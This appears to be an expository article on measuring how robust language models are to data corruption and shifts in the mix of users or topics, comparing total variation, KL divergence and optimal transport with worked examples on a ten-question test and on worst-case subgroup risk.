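# Distributional robustness of language models to data corruption and subpopulation shift

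## What can change in a language model's data, and how is the size of a change measured?

Distributional robustness is a statistical model's ability to stay accurate when the data it receives differ from its training or test data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the term to Huber, who coined it in 1981 for methods that still lead to sound decisions when some data points are outliers. The subject has since spread through operations research and machine learning and now includes language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text that reply to text with text.

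A developer measures a language model's error rate on a fixed set of test questions, but users write their own questions, with their own spelling, subjects and habits. The measured error rate applies to users' questions only as far as they resemble the test questions, so anyone relying on it needs to measure how similar the two sets are. Probability theory offers several ways to do this, and they can give very different values for the same change.

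### Distributions, risk and kinds of change

A distribution gives every possible item of data a probability. For a model that answers questions, an item is an input text $x$ paired with its correct answer $y$. Nobody can write down the distribution of everything that people will ask, but a test set of $n$ items defines a distribution, called the empirical distribution, that gives each item probability $1/n$.

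A loss function puts a number on a single answer. Under 0/1 loss the number is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model $f$ is its average loss over a distribution $P$,

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

and with 0/1 loss this is simply the error rate. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish the true risk, an average over the unknown distribution of all inputs, from the empirical risk, an average over a sample. A large sample from the right distribution brings the empirical risk close to the true one. A large sample from the wrong distribution gives a precise estimate of something else.

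*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sorts changes in a distribution by whether they alter its support, the set of items with nonzero probability. Data corruption alters the support. For example, a test contains "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" but a user types "wat yr did berlin wall come down". The paper's examples outside text include street noise behind recorded speech and rounding errors in financial data. Subpopulation shift keeps the same support but changes the probabilities of the items in it. Suppose a company tests its customer-service chatbot on a set of questions, 90% about bills and 10% about refunds. After a product recall, half of the incoming questions are about refunds, though those questions are worded as they were before.

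In *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Liu, Li and colleagues apply the same division to language models. A change in the style of the questions counts as data corruption, and a change in the ratio of topics counts as subpopulation shift. Because the answers are free text, computing 0/1 loss requires deciding which ones are wrong, and the researchers use GPT-4 for this.

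Tamang and colleagues describe concept shift as a change in $P(y\mid x)$, the distribution of the answer given the input. For example, an election can change the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" without changing the question. Typos, rewordings and new mixtures of topics change only $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs, which they call covariate shift.

In text, subpopulation shift and corruption are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Suppose a law firm signs up as a customer. If one test question in a thousand already concerns contract law, the firm's texts shift the weights. If no test question does, they fall outside the support, which counts as corruption under the definition of Blanchet and colleagues, even though nobody has damaged anything. People also rarely type the same long prompt twice, so at the level of exact strings almost any new batch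 of prompts has a new support. Subpopulation shift is therefore a usable idea only if texts within a group are treated as interchangeable.

The division is still useful because a model can withstand one kind of change and fail under the other. Blanchet and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models robust to subpopulation shift remained vulnerable to corruption.

### Changed test data and changed training data

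When only the test data changes, the model $f$ stays the same but is evaluated on a distribution $Q$ instead of $P$. To measure the effect, we compare $R_Q(f)$ with $R_P(f)$. If we know the model's loss on each text, we can calculate the effect of any new mixture of those texts with simple arithmetic.

A change in training data alters the model. Training takes a distribution and returns a model, so a corrupted distribution returns a different model $f'$, and the effect is measured by comparing $R_P(f)$ with $R_P(f')$ on the same clean test. This difference cannot be calculated from the losses of $f$ on individual examples. A document planted in the training data can change how the model answers questions that look nothing like that document, and the size of the effect depends on the training procedure as much as on the document.

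The data a model receives in use can also differ from the data it was trained on. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses $P$ for the user prompts in a model's instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies, and $Q$ for the prompts that arrive after release. A distance between $P$ and $Q$ measures how much users' prompts differ from those in the model's instruction tuning, even though no data has been corrupted and the model stays fixed after training.

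### A test of ten questions

The measures can be compared on a test of ten questions, each with weight 0.1. The model answers two wrongly, so its risk is 0.2. Four others are fragile, meaning that the model answers them correctly as written but each has a rewording at distance 0.1 that makes it fail. The last four are solid, meaning that the model answers them correctly under every rewording.

"Distance 0.1" presupposes a scale of difference between texts. Finding such a scale is a real problem, but it can wait until we have introduced the measures. For now, we assume that the questions are well separated, so that any version of one question lies at least 0.3 from any version of another. We also assume that rewording a question never changes the right answer, and that the failing pair still fails when reworded.

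If users reword all ten questions by 0.1 and happen to choose the wording of each fragile question that makes the model fail, the risk rises to 0.6. If instead the texts stay the same but the two failing questions' share of the traffic grows from 20% to 50%, each failing question has weight 0.25 and each of the other eight has weight 0.0625. The risk is then 0.5.

### Total variation and KL divergence

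Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. For distributions on a list of texts it equals half the summed difference of the weights:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|.$$

When the shares change, the two failing questions each gain 0.15 in probability and the other eight each lose 0.0375. The absolute changes sum to 0.6, and half of that sum, 0.3, is the total variation distance. The probability of drawing a failing question rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and no event's probability changes by more than that.

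Rewording all ten questions gives a total variation of 1, the highest possible value, because the probability that the text exactly matches one of the original ten falls from 1 to 0. Total variation would also be 1 if the users had added a single comma to each question or replaced all ten with unrelated text.

Under 0/1 loss total variation has one very convenient property. "The model answers wrongly" is itself an event, so the definition gives at once

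$$|R_Q(f)-R_P(f)|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

For the change of shares, the bound is exact, since total variation is 0.3 and risk rises by 0.3. For the rewording, it allows a rise of up to 1, which adds no information. The measure is most useful when someone replaces a small fraction of the data with arbitrary material. Kuhn and colleagues note that if a fraction $r$ of a data set comes from a contaminating source, its distribution is within total variation $r$ of the clean one, whatever the contaminating material is. A collection with 1% planted documents is therefore at most 0.01 from the clean distribution. But the inequality above holds for a fixed $f$, so it does not limit how much the planted documents can affect a model trained on them.

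KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

With $P$ as the original test and $Q$ as the test with changed shares, this comes to

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.2}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.8}\approx 0.458-0.235=0.223.$$

In the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is about 0.193. The order matters, which is one reason KL is called a "divergence" rather than a "distance". For the rewording, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is infinite because each new text has positive probability under $Q$ and zero probability under $P$, so the ratio has a zero in its denominator.

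*Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (Liu and Liu, 2026) attributes both failures to the fact that total variation and KL divergence compare only the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same location. Even a slight change to a text moves it to a new location, leaving nothing at the old one to compare. This is often tolerable in a spreadsheet of ages and incomes, where values recur, but it is a bigger problem in a collection of sentences, since most sentences don't recur.

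### Optimal transport

The remedy is to ask how far the probability has moved. The idea goes back to a memoir of 1781 in which Gaspard Monge asked how to carry a pile of sand into a ditch of equal volume with the least effort. In Monge's version, as Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, explain, all the sand at one spot must go to one destination, and some problems then have no solution. A single heap cannot fill two separate holes. In the twentieth century Leonid Kantorovich let the sand from one spot go to several places. A plan of his kind is a coupling: a joint distribution $\pi$ over pairs $(z,z')$ that has $P$ as its first marginal and $Q$ as its second. Given a cost $c(z,z')$ for turning item $z$ into item $z'$, the optimal transport distance is the average cost of the cheapest coupling:

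$$\mathrm{OT}_c(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

If the cost is the $p$-th power of a proper distance, the $p$-th root of the result is the Wasserstein distance $W_p$. Answering the ten questions requires only $p=1$.

The rewording moves each question's weight of 0.1 a distance of 0.1 to its new version, for a total of $10\times0.1\times0.1=0.1$. No other plan has a smaller total, because every new text is closer to its own original than to any other question. The total equals the distance the typical question moved, so it summarizes the change about as well as a single number can.

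Measuring the change of shares by transport requires Kantorovich's formulation, which allows the weight on one question to be split. Each of the eight shrinking questions keeps 0.0625 of its weight and sends 0.0375 to the failing pair. The plan moves 0.3 of the probability in all, so the transport distance is 0.3 times how far that probability travels. This is 0.09 if the eight questions lie at 0.3 from the failing pair, and 0.24 if they lie at 0.8. By this measure, the change of shares is slightly smaller than the rewording if the growing group's subject is close to that of the other questions, and more than twice as large if it is far from them. Total variation and KL divergence have the same values in either case.

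The table adds two partial rewordings to the changes already discussed.

| Change to the ten questions | Total variation | KL divergence | Transport | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten reworded by 0.1 | 1 | infinite | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Only the four fragile ones reworded by 0.1 | 0.4 | infinite | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Only the four solid ones reworded by 0.1 | 0.4 | infinite | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Failing pair's share raised from 20% to 50% | 0.3 | 0.223 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.5 |

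The two middle rows have the same value for every distance, but one change triples the error rate while the other leaves it untouched. None of the three measures can distinguish them, because each compares two distributions without reference to the model. Liu and Liu raise the same problem for decisions in operations research, such as how much stock to order. Two distributions can be far apart and lead to nearly the same best decision, while a slight shift can cause a large loss if it moves probability across a boundary where the best decision changes. They propose defining the transport cost from $z$ to $z'$ as the loss from having planned for $z$ and met $z'$. The alternative is to keep the distance as it is and account for the model afterwards, through its risk.

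The measures are related, though only in one direction. As *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) sets out, total variation is itself a transport distance, with a cost of 1 for any change whatever and 0 for none. In a space whose two most distant points are $\mathrm{diam}$ apart,

$$W_1(P,Q)\le \mathrm{diam}\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le \mathrm{diam}\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

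Two distributions that are close in KL divergence are therefore also close in the other two measures, if the space is bounded. The converse is false. In the rewording example, the transport distance is 0.1, but the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite.

Chewi and colleagues also state that $W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$ holds exactly when the average of every 1-Lipschitz function differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between $P$ and $Q$. A 1-Lipschitz function changes no faster than the distance does, but 0/1 loss can change faster. On a fragile question it jumps from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, a slope of 10, so a transport distance of 0.04 can raise the risk by 0.4. How much a small transport distance limits the rise in risk therefore depends on the model's margin around each text.

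The coupling that turns $P$ into $Q$ with the least movement may not describe what actually happened. Liu and Liu illustrate this with the distributions of bone density at ages 40 and 50. These are consistent with everybody's density shifting a little, but equally consistent with people trading places across the whole range, which would have quite different consequences for an individual patient's treatment. Assuming the least movement is reasonable for rewordings. But if half of a chatbot's users leave and new ones arrive, this coupling pairs each departed user's question with the nearest new one, even though nobody reworded a question.

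### What transport on text requires

Everything so far assumed a way to measure the distance between two texts. Counting changed characters is a poor measure because it doesn't track meaning. "Is this mushroom edible?" differs by only two letters from "Is this mushroom inedible?", which has the opposite meaning, but shares few words with "Can I eat this fungus?", which means nearly the same thing.

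The usual solution is an embedding, in which a trained model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A common measure between vectors is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) notes that it is not a metric. Two vectors at an angle of 60° have cosine distance 0.5, but the distances over two steps of 30° are 0.134 each and add up to only 0.268. Optimal transport can still use cosine distance, because the definition that Kuhn and colleagues use only requires a cost function to be non-negative, satisfy a mild continuity condition and be zero for an item that does not move. However, the theorems that need a true metric, including the guarantee about averages, no longer apply without modification.

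Liu and colleagues make many decisions in defining such a cost. They embed the original and reworded versions of each question with a model from OpenAI and take the cosine between the two embeddings. They multiply it by the length of the longer version divided by that of the shorter, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They then ask GPT-4 whether both versions pose the same question, and set the cost to infinity if its answer is no.

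Their printed formula uses cosine similarity where one would expect cosine distance. Taken literally, it gives an unchanged question a positive penalty, although the penalty for no change should be zero, and it gives less similar questions smaller penalties. They describe the term as a penalty on changes in meaning, so they presumably meant 1 minus the similarity.

Each of these decisions affects the measurement before any model is tested. The embedding determines which texts count as similar, and if its vectors barely register a negation, then swapping "edible" for "inedible" counts as almost no change. The length ratio makes a rewording that doubles the number of tokens count as twice as large a change as one of equal length with the same cosine. This is an assumption about how users write, and not an obvious one, since many of them ramble. GPT-4's verdict determines which rewordings of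 a question are allowed, so a wrong verdict puts the limit in the wrong place. Blanchet and colleagues, whose data are tables of numbers, use squared distance for the inputs and treat any change in the label as infinitely large. A mislabelled example is then infinitely far from a correct one, and so is any concept shift, which has to be measured with different tools.

Transport can also compare two individual texts, which is how it first became popular in language processing. *Word Mover's Distance*, a method from 2015, treats each document as a bag of word vectors and measures how far one document's words must move to match the other's. *SOL* (2026), a method for measuring gaps between whole text distributions, describes itself as part of this line of work, along with a later variant that treats documents as distributions over topics and topics as distributions over words. Because a bag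 has no order, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are at distance zero. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Contextual Relations* (2026) mentions that encoding each token's position in its vector fixes this. Ignoring order is sometimes useful, however. *Document-Level Text Generation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Optimal Transport* (2025) moves whole sentences between documents, and it notes that professional translators between Japanese and English often rearrange and merge sentences. For robustness, the natural unit to move is a whole text, such as one question, and the distribution covers all such texts.

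### Distances from samples

Both distributions were fully known in the ten-question test, but in practice an analyst has one sample from $P$ and another from $Q$. Seegmiller and Preum point out that text has no known ground-truth distribution to check against, and they work with 1,000 prompts from each distribution.

Total variation and KL divergence are uninformative when computed directly on samples of raw text. Two samples of 1,000 prompts from the same population of users will have almost no strings in common apart from a few greetings, so total variation will be close to 1 and KL divergence infinite, although the population has not changed. One way to make these measures usable is to group the texts first. MAUVE, one of the measures that Seegmiller and Preum apply, divides an embedding space into cells and compares how often each sample falls into each cell. Information-based measures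 then work, but they do not detect movement within a cell.

Transport distance stays finite between samples, which Chewi and colleagues give as a reason why statisticians adopted it. However, estimates of it converge slowly in high dimensions. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show that for data of dimension $d$, the $W_1$ distance between a sample of size $n$ and its underlying distribution shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the error therefore takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is about a thousand times as much in 10 dimensions and about $10^{15}$ times as much in 50. At $d=100$, going from one text to a thousand reduces the error by only about 7%, ignoring constants. In high dimensions, each point in a new sample is far from its nearest neighbour in the old one, so the distance between the two samples is large even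 when both come from the same source.

*Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (2019) concludes that no estimator of the distance can avoid this problem unless there is structure to exploit. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) also finds that, without further assumptions, the distance between two distributions is as hard to estimate as the distributions themselves, but it shows that the simpler of the two determines how quickly the estimate improves with more data. Text may well have such structure. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the prompts sent to one customer-service bot probably occupy only a small part of that space.

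Another option is to replace the transport distance with a slightly different quantity that is practical to compute for large collections. Entropic optimal transport adds a term that favours spread-out plans. According to *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (2025), this version avoids the curse of dimensionality, and the Sinkhorn algorithm computes it quickly. *SOL* uses sliced distances, which compare the distributions along one-dimensional projections, where transport is easy to compute.

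A raw distance between two samples is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two samples from the same source would be. Seegmiller and Preum compute random baselines for this purpose. A stability score in the style of Blanchet and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it is defined by changes to the observed test set. The score therefore describes that test set, and whether it also describes the wider population of questions is a separate statistical problem.

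### How high can risk go, and how small a change is enough?

Once there is a distance, the model can come back in. Fix a radius $\varepsilon$ and look at every distribution within that distance of the observed one. The highest risk among them is the worst-case risk:

$$\overline{R}(\varepsilon)=\sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}R_Q(f).$$

Or fix a level of risk $r$ and look for the nearest distribution that reaches it. Its distance is the model's stability:

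$$S(r)=\inf\{D(Q,P): R_Q(f)\ge r\}.$$

On the ten questions, with transport as the distance, rewording fragile questions raises risk the most for a given distance. Each unit of probability moved this way adds 0.1 to the distance and one unit to the risk, so the worst-case risk is $0.2+10\varepsilon$ until all four fragile questions fail, at $\varepsilon=0.04$ and a risk of 0.6. Beyond that point, an adversary has to shift weight from the solid questions to failing text at least 0.3 away, so each further increase in risk takes at least three times as much distance. The same formula gives stability, the distance at which risk reaches a chosen level, which is 0.03 for a risk of 0.5.

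Searching over all distributions sounds hopeless when the texts number more than ten. For transport there is a shortcut, which Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models*, state in general form:

$$\overline{R}(\varepsilon)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\max_{z'}\{\ell(z')-\lambda c(z,z')\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

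Here $\ell(z')$ is the model's loss on item $z'$ and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance. The formula replaces the search over distributions with a separate search around each text and a choice of $\lambda$. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $\lambda=10$, so that $\lambda\varepsilon=0.3$. The failing pair contributes $0.2\times1=0.2$. Moving a fragile question until the model fails it adds 1 to the loss but incurs a penalty of $10\times0.1=1$, so it contributes nothing. A solid question would have to move at least 0.3, for a penalty of at least 3, so it is better left unmoved. The total is $0.3+0.2=0.5$, which matches the direct calculation. This is the minimum, and $\lambda=5$ and $\lambda=20$ give larger totals of 0.55 and 0.8.

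Worst-case risk and stability hold the same information, but computing worst-case risk requires choosing a radius, while computing stability requires choosing a tolerable error rate. The radius is hard to choose because few people have an opinion on whether users will drift by 0.03 or by 0.3 in an embedding space. Blanchet and colleagues prefer to start from the risk, and note that the threshold is easy to set with 0/1 loss because it is the highest error rate one is prepared to accept. People who train models tend to start from the radius, because distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes worst-case risk within a given distance.

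The choice of $D$ determines which distributions are candidates for the worst case. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) describes the trade-off. The worst distribution in a KL divergence ball has a closed-form solution, but the ball contains no distribution with texts absent from the original data, so a model can appear robust simply because new rephrasings were excluded. A transport ball includes distributions with new texts, but finding the worst one is generally intractable for neural networks, and the usual approximations can be too pessimistic.

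Under KL divergence, the only way to reach an error rate of 50% on the ten questions is to raise the failing pair's share to half, which is a distance of 0.223. Under transport distance, the shortest way is through the rewordings, at a distance of 0.03. These two distances can't be compared to judge which change is more dangerous, because KL divergence is measured in logarithms of probability ratios and transport distance in units of an embedding, and neither definition provides a conversion between them.

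## How little must the mix of users or topics change before a model fails?

If users keep their wording and only the shares of different questions change, a fixed model's error rate can rise only because the questions it already gets wrong become more common. The more the shares change, the higher it can rise. An evaluator can fix the size of a group of users and calculate the model's loss on the worst group of that size, or fix an error rate and calculate the smallest reweighting, in KL divergence, that reaches it. Both calculations need only the model's loss on each question. But with 0/1 loss, the result depends only on the ordinary error rate, so an evaluator who wants to learn more has to change the loss or decide in advance which groups matter.

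### The worst group of a given size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, count a distribution $Q$ as a subpopulation of size at least $\alpha$ if the observed distribution $P$ is a mixture that contains it in that proportion:

$$P=aQ+(1-a)Q',\qquad a\ge\alpha.$$

The remainder $Q'$ can be any distribution. In terms of weights, this means that no question's weight may grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$, which is fivefold for a group of one fifth. The worst subpopulation gives the full increase to the questions with the highest losses and drops the rest, so its risk is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. In finance this average is known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), where it describes a portfolio's losses on its worst days. It has a convenient formula,

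$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The best $\eta$ is the cutoff that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses from the others. In the ten-question example with $\alpha=0.4$, the cutoff is 0 and the formula gives $0.2/0.4=0.5$. The worst four questions are the two failures plus any two of the others.

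An evaluator who has no group size in mind can instead choose a tolerable loss and find the smallest group size $\alpha$ at which the worst group's loss stays within that limit. Li and colleagues call this value a certificate of robustness. A smaller certificate is better because it covers smaller groups. For a tolerable error rate of 50%, the ten-question model has a certificate of 0.4, so every group that makes up at least 40% of the test has an error rate of 50% or less.

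The guarantee's main attraction is that it requires no list of groups, because the people a model serves worst often belong to a combination that nobody thought to list. Li and colleagues found that the error of a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin varied far more across combinations of age and race than across either alone.

### The smallest reweighting that reaches a threshold

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, compute stability with KL divergence as the distance. Their score, $I_r$, is the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ at which the model's risk reaches $r$. The criterion of Blanchet and colleagues reduces to this quantity when any alteration of a text is infinitely costly. As with transport, a dual formula replaces the search over distributions, this time with a choice of one number, $h$:

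$$I_r=\max_{h\ge0}\big\{hr-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{h\ell}]\big\}.$$

The proof is short. Multiply each question's weight by $e^{h\ell}$, rescale so that the weights sum to 1, and call the result $P_h$. Since KL divergence is never negative,

$$0\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_h)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)-h\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]+\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{h\ell}].$$

Any $Q$ with a risk of at least $r$ is therefore at least $hr-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{h\ell}]$ away from $P$, whatever $h$ is. If $h is chosen so that $P_h$ has a risk of exactly $r$, then $Q=P_h$ attains the bound. This $P_h$ is the most sensitive distribution, and it multiplies each question's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the question's loss.

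For the ten questions and a threshold of 0.5, $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{h\ell}]=0.8+0.2e^h$, and the maximum is at $e^h=4$. The formula gives $0.5\log4-\log1.6=0.223$, which matches the distance calculated directly from the weights. The most sensitive distribution is again the one that raises the share of the two failing questions to half.

Namkoong and colleagues point out that the distance $I_r$ also appears in the theory of rare events, which makes a value like 0.223 easier to interpret. If someone draws $m$ questions at random from the original mix, the chance that the error rate reaches $r$ by luck is at most $e^{-mI_r}$. For 100 questions and a distance of 0.223, that bound is about 2 in 10 billion, so an operator who sees 50 wrong answers in a batch of 100 can be confident that something about the questions has changed.

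Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, arrived at the same mathematics from a different question: how much would a population have to change before a statistical finding changed sign? For a parameter $\theta$, such as a mean or a regression slope, they define

$$s=\sup_{Q}\big\{e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}:\ \theta(Q)=0\big\}.$$

Values near 1 mean a tiny change is enough to flip the sign, and values near 0 mean the sign is stable. For the mean of a variable $Z$, the value equals the smallest $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda Z}]$ over all $\lambda$. Setting $Z=\ell-r$ gives a score for a model's risk, $s=e^{-I_r}$, which is 0.8 for the ten questions. Based on experience, Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a signal of instability, but they say the right cutoff depends on how much change one expects.

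A change of sign matters most when someone compares two models. Some leaderboards ask people which of two chatbots' answers is better. Suppose chatbot A wins 510 of 1,000 such votes against chatbot B. If a vote for A scores $+1$ and a vote for B scores $-1$, A's lead is a positive mean. The s-value is $2\sqrt{0.51\times0.49}=0.9998$, so the result is about as fragile as possible, and deleting 21 of A's votes puts B ahead. This lead of 20 votes is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 100,000 votes split in the same ratio, the lead is more than six standard errors, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. But the s-value is the same, and deleting just over 2% of the votes, all from A, still reverses the order. More votes reduce the uncertainty about what this population of voters prefers, but they don't make the result more robust to a small change in the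 population.

### With 0/1 loss, only the error rate counts

Under 0/1 loss, the list of losses contains only zeros and ones, so the fraction of ones describes it completely. Call this fraction $e$. The formulas above become

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\{1,\ e/\alpha\},\qquad I_r=r\log\frac{r}{e}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-e}.$$

Neither depends on anything about the model except its error rate $e$. Any model that gets 10% of its questions wrong has an error rate of 50% on its worst fifth of questions, regardless of which ones it fails.

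| Error rate | Error rate on the worst fifth | KL divergence to reach 50% errors | s-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 1.27 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.92 |

Gupta and Rothenhäusler's cutoff of 0.6, applied to a 50% threshold, flags exactly the models with error rates above 10%, so finding them doesn't require optimisation over distributions.

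Two chatbots can have the same CVaR and the same KL stability but respond differently to a change in users. Suppose each fails on 10% of questions. The first makes mistakes on all kinds of questions, while the second fails on every question written in Scots, which make up 10% of the traffic, and on nothing else. If more Scots speakers sign up, the second chatbot's error rate climbs while the first one's barely changes. The "worst fifth" of questions is picked after the answers are marked, and half of those answers are wrong and half are right. For the first chatbot, that fifth matches no community of users, and no plausible change in the traffic would single it out.

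*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proved a version of this for worst-case risk within a ball around the data, measured by KL divergence or a related divergence. The worst-case risk depends on the model only through its ordinary risk, and rises with the ordinary risk until the worst-case risk reaches 1. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) gave the formula for CVaR in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. Holland (2024) named the phenomenon in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* and showed that it extends to quantiles of the loss and to the "tilted" risk, $\frac1\gamma\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma\ell}]$. The tilted risk has the same form as the logarithm in the KL dual.

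These papers mostly study training, where the result means that a classifier with the lowest possible error rate also minimises the worst-case criterion. For evaluation, it means that ranking models by KL stability under 0/1 loss gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Ranking them by CVaR also gives that order, except that models whose CVaR is already 1 are tied.

The scores still have one use, which is to convert an overall error rate into a limit on the error rate of any group of a given size. If a model fails on 2% of a test, no group that makes up 4% or more of the test can have an error rate above 50%. But the model could fail on every example from a group that makes up 1% of the test, and people usually worry about small groups.

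### Graded losses and repeated answers

The collapse requires a loss with only two values, so averaging over repeated answers can avoid it. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five classifiers, each 90% accurate, where at least four of the five are right on every item. Each classifier has a CVaR of 1 on its worst tenth of items. A system that picks one of the five at random for each item is also 90% accurate on average, but its chance of error on any item is at most 0.2, so its CVaR on the worst tenth is 0.2.

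Language models commonly choose their words by random sampling, so they are randomised systems of this kind. An evaluator can ask each question many times and use the fraction of wrong answers as the loss. Suppose a model gets each of the ten questions wrong one time in five. Its risk is 0.2, the same as that of the model that always fails the same two questions. But no reweighting of the questions can change this model's risk, so its stability for a 50% threshold is infinite, compared with 0.223 for the other model.

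Each question must be asked many times, because with few repetitions a model that is equally unreliable on every question can appear to have a weak spot. Suppose the true chance of error is 20% for every question on a long test, so the true CVaR on the worst fifth is also 20%. Asking each question once gives an estimate of 100%, because every score is then 0 or 1 and the wrong answers fill the worst fifth. Asking five times gives about 46%, because the questions that happened to go badly still end up in the worst fifth. Even fifty repetitions give about 28%.

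A graded loss, such as a mark out of ten or a cost in money, also has more than two values. Namkoong and colleagues used cumulative cost in a simulation of a server that handles three kinds of job. A scheduling policy trained by deep reinforcement learning had the lowest average cost, at 1,869, compared with 1,904 for a simple rule based on current delay costs and 2,337 for first come, first served. But for a threshold of about twice the trained policy's average, the simple rule had the highest stability, at 0.236, compared with 0.225 for the trained policy and 0.108 for first come, first served. The gap between the top two is small at that threshold and grows at higher ones. When the researchers then simulated five specific changes, such as surges in arrivals or slower service, the simple rule was indeed more robust.

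Estimating the KL score from a sample is easy to program, since it takes the dual formula with the sample average in place of $\mathbb{E}_P$ and a search over $h$. How accurate the estimate is depends on the threshold. The formula averages $e^{h\ell}$, and $h$ grows with $r$, so at a high threshold a handful of extreme losses dominates the average. Namkoong and colleagues analyse losses whose probability falls off roughly like $e^{-\sigma t}$. Up to logarithmic factors, the error of the estimate shrinks with sample size $n$ like

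$$n^{-\min\{1/2,\ a/(\sigma r)\}},$$

where $a$, between ½ and 1, describes the shape of the distribution. Take $\sigma=1$ and $a=0.8$. At a threshold of 1.5 the usual square-root rule holds, and halving the error takes four times as much data. At a threshold of 4 the exponent is 0.2, and halving the error takes 32 times as much. They prove that no other estimator escapes this. If the rate $\sigma$ is itself unknown, the error can shrink as slowly as $1/\log n$, and then halving it means squaring the sample size.

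A bounded loss, such as 0/1 loss, has no such extreme values, but stability is still hard to estimate when the model rarely fails. If the true error rate is 1%, a test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Reweighting those questions cannot then raise the error rate above zero, so the estimated stability is infinite, although the true distance to a 50% error rate is 1.61.

### Groups defined by topic, dialect or another chosen variable

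The worst fifth was meaningless because it could be picked question by question. The remedy is to choose a variable $Z$ that describes each question, such as its topic or its author's dialect, and to allow only the shares of its values to change. Questions with the same value then gain or lose weight together. All the formulas above still apply with $\ell$ replaced by $\mu(Z)$, where $\mu(z)$ is the average loss over questions with $Z=z$.

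Suppose 90% of the customer-service chatbot's questions are about bills and 10% are about refunds, and it fails on 2% of the bill questions and 30% of the refund questions. Its overall error rate is 4.8%. If its operator can tolerate 15%, refunds would have to grow to about 46% of the traffic to reach that limit, a KL divergence of 0.43 from the original mix. Without the restriction that only the topic shares change, the score would be 0.075. A product recall that raised refunds to half of all questions would bring the error rate to 16%, just over the limit. If another chatbot fails on 4.8% of the questions in each topic, changing the topic shares doesn't affect its error rate. Only the restricted score distinguishes the two chatbots, because their unrestricted scores are the same.

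The restriction can matter as much for other statistics. Gupta and Rothenhäusler use Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with the same fitted slope of 0.5 and the same p-value. In one, the points scatter around a straight line, and the slope has an s-value of 0.465 if everything about the data may change, but 0 if only the distribution of the horizontal variable may change. In another, the points follow a curve, so the slope depends on which part of the curve the data cover, and the s-value is 0.63 in both cases.

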